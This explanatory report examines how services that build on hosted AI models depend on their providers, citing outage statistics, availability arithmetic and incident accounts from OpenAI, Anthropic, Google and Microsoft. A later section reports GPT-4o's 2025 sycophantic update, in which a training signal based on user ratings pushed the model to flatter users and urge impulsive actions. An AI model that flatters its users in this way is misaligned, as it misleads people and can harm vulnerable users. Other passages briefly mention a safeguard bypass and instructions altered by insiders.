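# Dependence on centrally hosted AI models: outages, faulty updates, withdrawal and compromise as single points of failure

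## What does a service depend on when it uses a hosted model?

A hosted AI model runs on someone else's computers, and customers use it over a network without holding a copy. The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own service. The deployer's software sends requests to the model and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their leading models this way.

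Using a hosted model spares the deployer the cost of specialised hardware, but it also lets one company change or stop something that thousands of other organisations rely on. Engineers call a component a single point of failure if its failure alone stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. A hosted model can be a single point of failure for every service built on it.

### From the consulting room to the model and back

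Some hospitals now use software called an ambient scribe to write doctors' notes. According to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it, summarises the transcript as a note or letter, and can enter the result in the health record. More than 4,000 physicians and advanced practice providers at Cleveland Clinic have begun using a scribe from Ambience Healthcare, which OpenAI (2026) names among the companies that build on its API.

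The deployer here is the scribe company, and the hospital is one step, or possibly several, further from the hosted model. *Sub-Processors*, the scribe vendor Tandem Health's list of its suppliers, names Microsoft Azure for cloud computing and AI models and Eleven Labs for speech-to-text. A problem at either company can leave a doctor without a note.

Once the consultation is over and the transcript is ready, the vendor's software bundles the transcript with instructions (such as which headings the note should have), the name of a model, and a secret key that identifies the vendor's account. Up to this point the vendor controls everything and can see every change.

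The request then reaches the network edge, the servers that receive traffic, block attacks and forward the rest. Providers often rent this layer from a specialist such as Cloudflare. The deployer has no say in how it is set up, and a fault there looks like a slow or broken connection from the outside.

After a request passes the network edge, the provider runs an identity check. It looks up the key and checks whether the account exists, may use this model and is still within its quota. At Google, a system named Service Control does this for every API request, according to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes. On 12 June 2025 a policy entry with blank fields spread to Google's databases worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed on reading it. According to Google's own account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the faulty code had already gone through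 a region-by-region release but had never run, because only a policy change of this sort would trigger it. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reports that the crash also hit Spotify and some Cloudflare services, so a fault in one company's identity check reached another company's network edge. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate components fail through one shared cause. In such a case a deployer sees the error but cannot repair it, and the model itself may be working normally.

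Once the provider has accepted the request, a load balancer picks a machine to process it. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, describe the load balancer used at Microsoft, which checks which machines are healthy and how much chip capacity is free, and groups requests into batches. Routing can also determine which model answers. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) cites OpenAI's description of GPT-5 as a system that routes in real time according to the complexity of the request, the tools it needs and the user's apparent intent. The model name in the request may itself be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version. A snapshot, by contrast, is a dated version whose weights the provider promises not to change. The provider controls all of this, and the deployer sees very little of it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before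 You Deploy*, cite a case from August 2025 in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no change to the API.

Filters check the text for dangerous content. According to *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), automated checks run on every request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and block, among other things, laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms in biology. The checks are deliberately conservative, so a specialist's dictation could conceivably trigger one. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a refusal arrives as a normal response labelled "refusal", not as an error. The deployer can detect it if its software checks for that label, but scribe software that checks only for error codes would treat it as a finished note. If the provider makes the filter stricter, the deployer can tell only by noticing more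 refusals.

The provider may add its own instructions to the deployer's, and even a single line can affect the model's performance. In April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code, its programming tool, to keep its messages short, and later measured a 3% drop on one of its evaluations (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Claude Code is a finished product, so the provider writes most of its standing instructions. A deployer who calls the API directly writes most of the instructions itself and is less exposed, though it cannot read any that the provider adds.

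The request then reaches the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Accelerator chips, which are processors built for the model's arithmetic, hold the weights, and inference software runs the calculation. Engineers call everything around the weights (routing, hardware, inference software, filters, provider-side instructions) the serving stack, and a fault in it can make answers worse even if the weights haven't changed. InfoQ (2025) reported on three such bugs, which lowered the quality of responses from Anthropic's Claude models in August and early September 2025, and on the difficulty of running one service across three different hardware platforms. A provider can also save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision, but this sometimes makes the model less accurate.

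The scribe company gets back a string of text and whatever technical data the provider chooses to attach. An older version, a cheaper substitute or a quantised copy of the model could have produced a similar-looking reply, so *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a paper on how to verify hosted models, treats the model name in an API as an unverified claim. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared providers that host the same open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Speed, the length of text a service accepts and the ease of recovering from errors varied enough between providers to change how applications turned out. The data are a sample from one platform, so they cannot show how common such differences are across the market.

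### How installed software differs

The provider of a hosted model can change its weights, safety policies or serving stack without changing the address that customers use. Heidi Health, which sells a scribe, lists among its own product's drawbacks that the software is not installed locally and updates itself automatically. By contrast, a hospital that installs a program on its own servers holds a copy of it. Its technical staff can try a new version on a test machine first, and they can often postpone or refuse the update while the old copy keeps running. Chishti and colleagues describe this as normal practice in software supply, where each change has a version number and the customer tests it before explicitly adopting it.

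Hosted models differ from installed software only in degree. Much installed software also updates itself, and a customer who refuses updates for years accumulates security holes. An organisation can also run an open-weight model on computers it controls, known as local hosting. NHS England warns that organisations lack control over how externally hosted models work and handle data, but adds that on-premises models carry risks as well.

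It is hard to tell from complaints how often providers change a model without announcing it. Chishti and colleagues gave 25 programming tasks to several Claude models by hand, three to five times each. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, and they took this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. With so few runs, chance would explain the result about as well, and they acknowledge that a deployer cannot distinguish between new weights, new safety policies, a new serving system and ordinary randomness. They also rely on a finding by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They say this happened without a version change, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of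 LLM APIs* that the study compared explicitly different versions.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is that the model stops responding. The deployer must then wait, unless they have prepared a substitute to switch requests to, which is called failover.

A hosted model can also keep answering but behave differently because the provider has changed something. If an update is faulty, the provider can return to the earlier version (rollback). The usual precaution is a staged rollout, in which the provider gives the update to a small share of users and widens it only if no fault appears. The deployer controls neither of these, but can request a named snapshot instead of an alias (version pinning). This keeps the weights the same, though the serving stack may still change.

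A provider can also withdraw a model for commercial, legal or safety reasons, or bring it back in altered form. For example, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with a newly trained filter to block a reported way of bypassing the model's safeguards.

Lastly, an intruder or an insider may alter the model or its surroundings. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's model Grok with modified provider-side instructions. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In all three, changed instructions led to changed answers, so a deployer who notices strange output cannot tell from the output alone whether the cause is a mistake or sabotage.

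### Why a wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one

When a hosted model fails to answer, it usually returns an error code, which automatic monitoring can easily detect. Monitoring caught 115 (about 74%) of the 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues examined at Microsoft, from April to June 2025, before customers reported them. The symptom was a generic server error in the same share of incidents. Only about five of the 156 were caused by a configuration fault that produced invalid output. This may be because such faults are rare, or equally because they seldom get into an incident database, since someone has to notice an incident before recording it.

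The Claude Code episode suggests the second reading deserves some weight. Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March 2026. On 26 March it shipped a bug that made the tool discard its earlier reasoning at every turn, and on 16 April came the instruction to be brief. Each change touched a different group of users on a different schedule. Anthropic writes that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and that its own evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and finding its cause took more than a week. This was a company with full access to its own code. (The API was unaffected, so deployers who called the models directly had nothing to find.)

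Deployers can look for changes themselves, within limits. Before a language model emits a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 API endpoints every hour for more than four months and requested one token in reply. The log probabilities vary even when nobody has changed anything, because the chips process each request in a batch with other users' requests, and the next request may run on different hardware. The researchers therefore averaged each token's log probability over 24 samples, compared that with the average over the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They flagged a change only if this difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

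They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, replied that they could not share details, and two others did not reply. The method costs only roughly 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it shows only that something has changed, and a harmless software upgrade may trigger it as readily as a damaged model. It also requires the provider to return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway (software that passes requests on to one of several providers), just 23% of the endpoints that responded did so.

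The last safeguard is the clinician who reads the output. NHS England tells hospitals to have clinicians review and approve every output, but the same document lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's work too readily, as a risk to manage. A doctor will notice if the model returns nothing, but is much more likely to miss an error in a fluent note. One of the guidance's examples is a note that turns a patient's hypothetical remark into a confirmed diagnosis.

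### Dependence in series

For missing answers, at least, there is simple arithmetic. Availability is the share of time in which a service does its job when asked. AWS's *Availability*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, calls a dependency "hard" if its interruption directly interrupts the service that uses it, and "soft" if the service can compensate. When every component is a hard dependency and they fail independently, their availabilities multiply:

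A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Take a scribe application that works 99.9% of the time, a network edge at 99.95% and a model API at 99.5%. These are illustrative figures; measured ones vary by provider and period. Then

0.999 × 0.9995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.9935

The doctor has a working scribe about 99.35% of the time, which leaves about 57 hours of failure a year. The model API alone accounts for about 44 of those hours, and 48 would remain even if the vendor's own application never failed. NHS England's example of an availability target that a hospital might write into its contract is 99.9%, which allows under nine hours of failure a year. A vendor that relies on this chain could not expect to meet that target just by improving its own software.

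Multiplying availabilities gives only a rough order of magnitude, according to AWS's *Availability with dependencies*, because the inputs are targets or estimates and components often do better than their targets. The calculation also assumes that layers fail independently, and the Google outage shows that they may not. When two layers go down together, the same hours count once instead of twice, so with these three availabilities the total downtime could be anywhere from 44 to 57 hours. Such overlap slightly reduces the total downtime of a chain, but a backup is useless if it goes down at the same time as the first service.

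The 57 hours of downtime stop a service only if it has a hard dependency, meaning it cannot work without the model. A doctor who can still type the note has a soft dependency, and the outage affects the doctor's time more than the patient's care. A monitor that counts successful responses will also record a refusal or a confidently worded but wrong note as uptime.

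## How often do hosted models become unavailable, and why?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the percentage of the past 90 days in which each of their services worked. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, on 4 September 2026 OpenAI reported 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.94% for its APIs, while Anthropic reported 99.4% for its chatbot site claude.ai and 99.5% for its API. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so ChatGPT was down for just under eight hours and claude.ai for about 13. The gap was wider for the APIs, which deployers use, with about 1.3 hours of downtime at OpenAI and 10.8 at Anthropic.

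These figures can change a lot within months. The table also shows the availability that OpenAI (2026) reported for December 2025 to March 2026 and that Anthropic (2026) reported on 10 June.

| Service | 90 days to | Availability | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | March 2026 | 99.99% | 0.2 |
| OpenAI APIs | early September 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 |
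| ChatGPT | early September 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 |
| Anthropic API | 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 |
| Anthropic API | early September 2026 | 99.5% | 10.8 |
| claude.ai | 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 |
| claude.ai | early September 2026 | 99.4% | 13.0 |

Outages continued into the autumn. On 13 November, Anthropic (2026) logged a login fault that lasted about two hours, and then two and a half hours of degraded service that also affected the API. Three days later, another incident affected the API for 73 minutes.

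Incident counts can make a service look less reliable than its availability figures do. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), a third-party tally of status notices, lists 35 incidents for July 2026, 40 for September and 43 for October. For Claude, Pingoru (2026) counts 44 in July and nine in September. OpenAI had at least one incident open during 58% of the hours in July, yet it reported 99.94% availability for its APIs over a 90-day period that included that month. Many incidents are small. In November, for example, Anthropic kept one open for more than two days because some people, mostly new users, could not sign in to its iPhone app through Apple.

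### What an average leaves out

OpenAI notes that its availability percentages combine all price tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer may fare better or worse. Even within a single incident, downtime can depend on which of a provider's models a customer uses. Anthropic's log for 5 June 2026 records an incident that began at 15:08 UTC and affected five models. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered after 17 minutes, Sonnet 4.6 after 75, and Opus 4.5 after 141.

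Partial outages also count for less than their full length. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, set out the industry's usual method. A major outage affects most users of a service and a partial outage affects a fairly small fraction. If a day has M minutes of major outage and P minutes of partial outage, its availability is

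A = 1 − (M + 0.3 × P) / 1,440

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Between July 2023 and August 2024 Anthropic recorded 1,675 minutes of outage on its API, all of it partial. That is about 28 hours, but the discount reduces it to a little over eight. The discount makes sense for a typical customer, whom a partial outage probably misses. A deployer that gets hit loses the full 28 hours. If Anthropic still applied the same discount in September 2026, its 10.8 hours could stand for as many as 36 hours of partial outage.

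Providers write these records themselves, often after a delay. On 3 September 2026, when several providers had trouble within hours of each other, complaints on the website Downdetector rose before the official notices appeared. The status page can also fail. Anthropic (2026) reported that an invalid security certificate kept users from reaching its status page for about three hours on 14 August.

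### The record up to August 2024

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident notice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI published up to 31 August 2024. The notices covered eight services: OpenAI's API, ChatGPT, the image generator DALL·E and the test site Playground; Anthropic's API, Claude and Console; and Character.AI's chatbots. The notices went back to February 2021 and included 542 incident reports.

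Time to resolve here runs from the provider's first "investigating" notice to its "resolved" notice, and time between failures runs from the start of one incident to the start of the next. Neither is quite the same as downtime. In a ChatGPT outage on 10 April 2024, user complaints rose from about 17:30, but OpenAI began investigating only at 17:56, so time to resolve leaves out about the first 26 minutes. It does include the time engineers spend checking that a fix holds, when the service may already be working again. This checking took up about 60% of the time to resolve for OpenAI's API and 48% for Anthropic's.

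| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to resolve (hours) | 1.23 | 0.77 | 1.32 | 0.93 |
| Mean time to resolve (hours) | 2.56 | 2.81 | 3.64 | 3.16 |
| Median time between failures (days) | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.04 | 1.74 |
| Mean time between failures (days) | 5.64 | 5.22 | 4.01 | 4.79 |
| Mean availability | 99.82% | 99.92% | 99.66% | 99.84% |

Chu and colleagues conclude from median recovery times that OpenAI's API recovered more slowly than Anthropic's. Anthropic's mean recovery time was longer, however, because slightly more of its incidents lasted over a day (7.7%, against 6.0% for OpenAI). The median is useful for planning for a typical outage, but the long incidents matter more to a deployer worried about losing a whole working day.

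Incidents on both APIs also come in clusters. The median time between failures is about two days, while the mean is more than five, and about 29% of OpenAI's incidents and 35% of Anthropic's began within a day of the previous one. Incidents were more common on weekdays and peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, so downtime is more likely when American businesses need the service. OpenAI's API had no recorded outage on 92.7% of days, but on its worst day availability fell to 80.6%.

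By September 2026, ChatGPT's availability was almost the same as in this older record. The availability of OpenAI's API had improved, while Anthropic's had fallen from 99.92% to 99.5%. Availability over a 90-day window can be unusually high or low by chance, so this comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

The study also counted how often one provider's services failed together. On 96% of the days when Anthropic's API had an outage, the Claude chatbot had one too, and about 72% of Anthropic's incident reports listed all three of its services. Only 8% of OpenAI's reports listed all four of its services, and 58% listed just one. OpenAI's API had an outage on about half the days when ChatGPT did. These daily figures somewhat exaggerate the link because they count two separate faults on one day as a joint failure. Switching from the API to the same provider's chatbot during an outage would have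 gained a deployer almost nothing at Anthropic but something at OpenAI.

Providers rarely explain why a service failed. Only about 6% of the incident reports explained the cause, and Anthropic published no such explanations for its API.

### What Microsoft's internal records add

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models and others for its customers, and two groups of researchers have used its internal incident records. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, gathered hundreds of thousands of incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. To study causes and fixes, they used only severe incidents with a detailed explanation on file, which two researchers labelled by hand with close agreement. Company policy kept the team from publishing the number of incidents in this smaller set.

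Slow or failing service was the main symptom in 49.8% of the severe incidents. In another 35.7%, something failed to deploy, such as a customer's custom-trained model or the computing resources behind it. In the remaining 14.5%, the service returned invalid answers or had a faulty content filter.

No single cause accounted for most of the incidents. Infrastructure faults, such as worn-out chips and network or storage problems, caused 27.2% of them, wrong or conflicting settings 24.5%, and bugs in code 21.5%. Misuse by customers caused 14.1% and operators' mistakes 12.7%. In one case, engineers configured far fewer copies of a model than they needed during maintenance, and the remaining copies could not handle the load.

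Although bugs caused more than a fifth of the incidents, engineers resolved only 7.6% of incidents by changing code. Writing and testing a fix takes time, so they usually looked for a faster remedy. They improvised one in 22.4% of cases and returned to an earlier version or setting in 15.2%. Another 19.7% of incidents cleared up without intervention. Incidents in AI services still took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as those in Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in the other services. These differences were probably due in part to the AI services' immaturity, as nearly half were still in development or preview.

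Ranganathan and colleagues studied a more recent set of 156 severe incidents, all of which involved running models rather than training or customising them. They attributed 94 incidents (about 60%) to the inference software, 31 to infrastructure, 25 to model configuration and six to operational failures.

Within that 60%, the largest groups were timeouts (about 40%) and exhausted resources (29%). A timeout means that a request took too long, but something else must have made it slow. When an incident's summary gave several causes, the researchers counted only the first. Their figures show fairly clearly that severe incidents often involve too much work for the available chips, but less clearly what led to the overload.

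In 75 of the 156 cases, the engineers only monitored the incident. They corrected code or settings in 44 cases, added capacity in 15, restarted machines in 14, sent traffic elsewhere in seven and deleted a deployment in one. A quarter of the incidents in April 2025 took longer than about 32 hours from onset to mitigation, and a quarter of those in May took longer than 49 hours. By contrast, Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic resolved roughly three quarters or more of their public incidents within three hours.

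The difference may come from what each record includes. About 96% of Microsoft's severe incidents affected only one endpoint, the address at which customers reach a deployed model, and such narrow faults might never appear on a public status page. Ranganathan and colleagues also report that monitoring gaps on little-used endpoints delayed detection, so a deployer that relies on an unpopular model may wait longer for anyone to notice a fault.

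### How a monitoring tool stopped OpenAI on 11 December 2024

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers managed by Kubernetes software. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the servers, and a data plane, which handles customers' requests. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the outage began with an attempt to improve reliability. Engineers wrote a telemetry service to collect better measurements of the control planes.

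The new service made every server in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and the work each request required grew with the size of the cluster. If that growth was proportional, a cluster with ten times as many servers put a hundred times the load on its control plane. On 10 December the engineers tried the service on a test cluster and saw no problem, because only clusters above a certain size were at risk. They had checked its use of processing power and memory, but not how many requests it would send to the control plane.

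The rollout to all clusters began at 14:51 Pacific time the next day. The control planes of most large clusters became overloaded, but customers noticed nothing at first because the data plane can run largely without the control plane. But programs in a cluster look up each other's addresses through DNS, the network's directory, and OpenAI's DNS needed the control plane. Each server kept copies of recent addresses, which expired over about 20 minutes. During that time, the faulty service spread to more clusters while the old addresses still worked.

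Engineers received alerts at 15:13 and had identified the cause by 15:16, when the first customers saw errors, but the rollout continued until 15:20. As the stored addresses expired, programs could no longer find each other, and their repeated lookups added to the load on the control planes. The disruption peaked at 15:40.

The obvious fix was to remove the telemetry service, but the engineers needed the control plane to do that, and it was too busy to accept their commands. They tried to reduce its load by simultaneously shrinking the clusters, blocking network access to its administrative functions, and adding servers to handle the waiting requests. The first cluster recovered at 16:36 and the last at 19:38. Some clusters stayed impaired in between because too many programs were simultaneously downloading what they needed to restart.

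The engineers knew the cause almost immediately, but customers still had more than four hours of disruption. OpenAI promised to roll out changes more slowly with better monitoring, give engineers emergency access to the control plane, and make the data plane less dependent on it.

### How a daily update disconnected servers in June 2025

The next outage began at 23:36 Pacific time on 9 June 2025. OpenAI traced it to a routine daily update of the operating system on its rented servers with GPUs, the chips that run the models. The update restarted a program that manages network connections. This program conflicted with another networking tool on the same servers and deleted all their network routes, so the chips were unreachable even though they still worked.

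Alerts went off at once. At 01:45 about 5% of requests were failing while OpenAI redistributed work among the remaining servers. At 02:00 engineers began reinstalling the affected machines from a clean copy, and at 06:49 they started using an automatic tool on the rest. At the worst point about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of API requests failed. The main API models were fully operational by 09:40 and the whole API by 12:30, almost 13 hours after the start.

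The worst period lasted from 02:00 to 08:00 in California, which was 10:00 to 16:00 in London, so a British deployer would have seen requests fail for most of a working day. But under the usual discount, the 13 hours of partial outage would count as about four hours.

OpenAI wrote that recovery took longer because it had no emergency tool for restoring the servers' network connections. Six months earlier, it had promised emergency access to its control planes. The missing tool was for a different fault, so its absence is not evidence that OpenAI broke that promise, but it may show the limits of fixing weaknesses one at a time. After the second outage, OpenAI switched off automatic daily updates on these servers.

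### The rollback that undid itself in July 2026

OpenAI's outage on Saturday 25 July 2026 was its fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web (2026). The outage was fairly short, but its cause is unusually well documented. OpenAI (2026) reported that a configuration update changed how requests travelled between internal services, and the new routes were incompatible with the running version of one service. That service could no longer fetch essential user data, so logins and other requests that relied on it failed for some users of ChatGPT, the API and the programming tool Codex.

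The first disruption began at about 01:59 Pacific time. Engineers restored the earlier configuration, and service returned by 02:50. They also tried to block the faulty configuration from being deployed again, but the block failed because of a bug in the deployment system, and an automatic process reinstalled it. Errors returned at about 04:24. The engineers repeated the rollback and applied the correct block, and service had fully recovered by 04:58. A deployer that moved its traffic back to OpenAI as soon as the first errors stopped would have met the second disruption an hour and a half later.

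OpenAI's other accounts from that summer mostly describe similar beginnings:

- On 2 June, OpenAI (2026) writes, a new configuration made one internal service open connections again and again, which used up capacity that several products shared. API answers were slow to start, and Codex rejected requests as if customers had exceeded their quota.
- On 14 July a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI (2026) reversed it after about 40 minutes.
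- On 21 July a supplier restarted a database by mistake, and some people could not log in. Models kept answering API requests throughout, according to OpenAI (2026), so a deployer may not have noticed anything.
- On 23 July a supplier's network maintenance reached more equipment than intended. OpenAI (2026) reports elevated errors over a period of nearly seven hours.

Each of these outages, like those in December 2024 and June 2025, began with a change or maintenance work in the serving stack or the infrastructure beneath it, and did not involve the model weights. An exception is the outage of 26 December 2024, which OpenAI's *High error rates for ChatGPT, APIs, and Sora* (2024) attributes to a power failure at a cloud company. This pattern may not hold for other incidents, because providers publish such accounts for only a minority of them. In Microsoft's fuller records, overload and worn-out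 hardware appear much more often.

### What a service-level agreement pays

A service-level agreement (SLA) is the part of a contract in which a provider promises a minimum availability and states what it owes if it misses that minimum. For cloud services, this is usually a service credit, a percentage off the bill, rather than compensation for lost business. The customer often has to claim the credit. Planned maintenance and outages caused by the customer's own mistakes normally do not count as downtime. Some deployers may have no SLA, since providers tend to reserve firm commitments for large customers or more expensive tiers.

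A promise of 99.9% monthly uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in 30 days. The outage of 11 December 2024 lasted 262 minutes, which alone would reduce that month's uptime to about 99.4% if every minute counted in full. Suppose a medical scribe vendor pays $20,000 a month for a model and its contract gives a 10% credit for such a month. If the outage made 1,000 doctors each spend an extra half hour typing notes, the vendor's $2,000 credit would equal $4 for each extra hour they worked. The hospital that employs them would receive nothing unless its own contract with the vendor provided for it.

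Reported availability also depends on how the contract measures it. Ranganathan and colleagues divide successful requests by all valid requests and leave out problems on the customer's side. By that measure, OpenAI's API was 75% available in the worst hours of June 2025. Under a contract that counts only minutes in which every request fails, those same hours might include no downtime.

It is reasonable for an SLA to exclude customers' mistakes, but error codes do not always identify them correctly. By convention, codes from 400 to 499 indicate an error by the sender. Microsoft's service returned code 408 (request took too long) in cases where its own servers went on to produce an answer after the connection had closed. OpenAI returned code 429 (too many requests) for the Codex requests it wrongly rejected on 2 June 2026. Under an SLA that sorts errors by code alone, failures like these count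 as the customer's fault and earn no credit.

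## How can one update degrade every deployment at once?

Service credits compensate for a model that fails to answer. If a faulty update only makes the answers worse, the provider usually owes nothing.

How far such an update spreads depends on which part of the service the provider changed. New weights affect everyone whose requests go to that model. A fault in the serving stack affects all requests that pass through the faulty machines, which can include requests to several models. A change to the provider's own product affects that product's users but usually not direct API customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually detailed accounts of each kind of case.

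### How a new reward signal made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

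The fault was in the model's weights. OpenAI trains each update partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and some count for more than others. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

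An extra training signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose, for illustration, that a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.74. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.74, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that its new signal, combined with changes to memory and training data that had each looked beneficial alone, had likewise weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

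OpenAI had tested the model on prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it went ahead with the release.

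*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a similar account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss it. Users who received the new version in the A/B test were more likely to come back each day, so the fault may have improved the metrics OpenAI used to judge the update. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

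By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, complaints and usage data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions it gives ChatGPT, which was quick but could only reduce the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites the former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin, who pointed out that instructions cannot simply switch off a tendency trained into the weights. On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and reached free users before paying ones.

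The earlier version, from late March, was itself one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The two reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations stretched over months and several versions, so the cases don't measure the harm done in those five days in April.

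OpenAI described this as a ChatGPT update, but it could also reach API customers. The Decoder noted at the time that the alias "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to whichever model ChatGPT was using. A deployer using that alias would have received the sycophantic version, and later the rollback, without changing its own software. It might not have known why its product behaved differently, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it prominently.

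### How Claude's answers got worse without new weights

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers because of three faults in the infrastructure that served them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) dates the first to 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for an upcoming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once, and they handled shorter requests badly.

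At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages probably went there too. Some customers therefore had a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

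The next fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's accelerator chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August (56.5 hours, according to Willison, 2025) and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

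The remaining fault began at almost the same time and was the hardest to find. Claude draws each token from the most likely candidates. Sorting all the candidates takes time because a model this large runs on dozens of chips, so Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely ones. In December 2024, its engineers had noticed that the most likely token was sometimes missing from the list and had added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens highest.

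On 26 August 2025, Anthropic's engineers deployed a correction for the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the approximate method, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the bug could disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of speed.

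These faults reached customers of Anthropic's API, which *Model output quality* (2025), the notice on the company's status page, lists among the affected services. Deployers who bought the same models through other clouds were mostly unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect either cloud.

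Repairs took between three days and six weeks, depending on the model and the cloud. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began, and the correction reached the last Bedrock servers on 18 September. Anthropic reversed the sampling change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported matching symptoms. Engineers never reproduced that bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

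Anthropic writes that it normally runs a set of evaluations and releases a change to a small "canary" group of users before everyone else. Neither step caught these faults. The evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. The routing fault, at 0.8% of requests, was also too small for an ordinary test to reveal. In a test of 1,000 questions, about eight would have gone to the wrong servers, and failing all eight would have lowered Claude's score by less than one percentage point.

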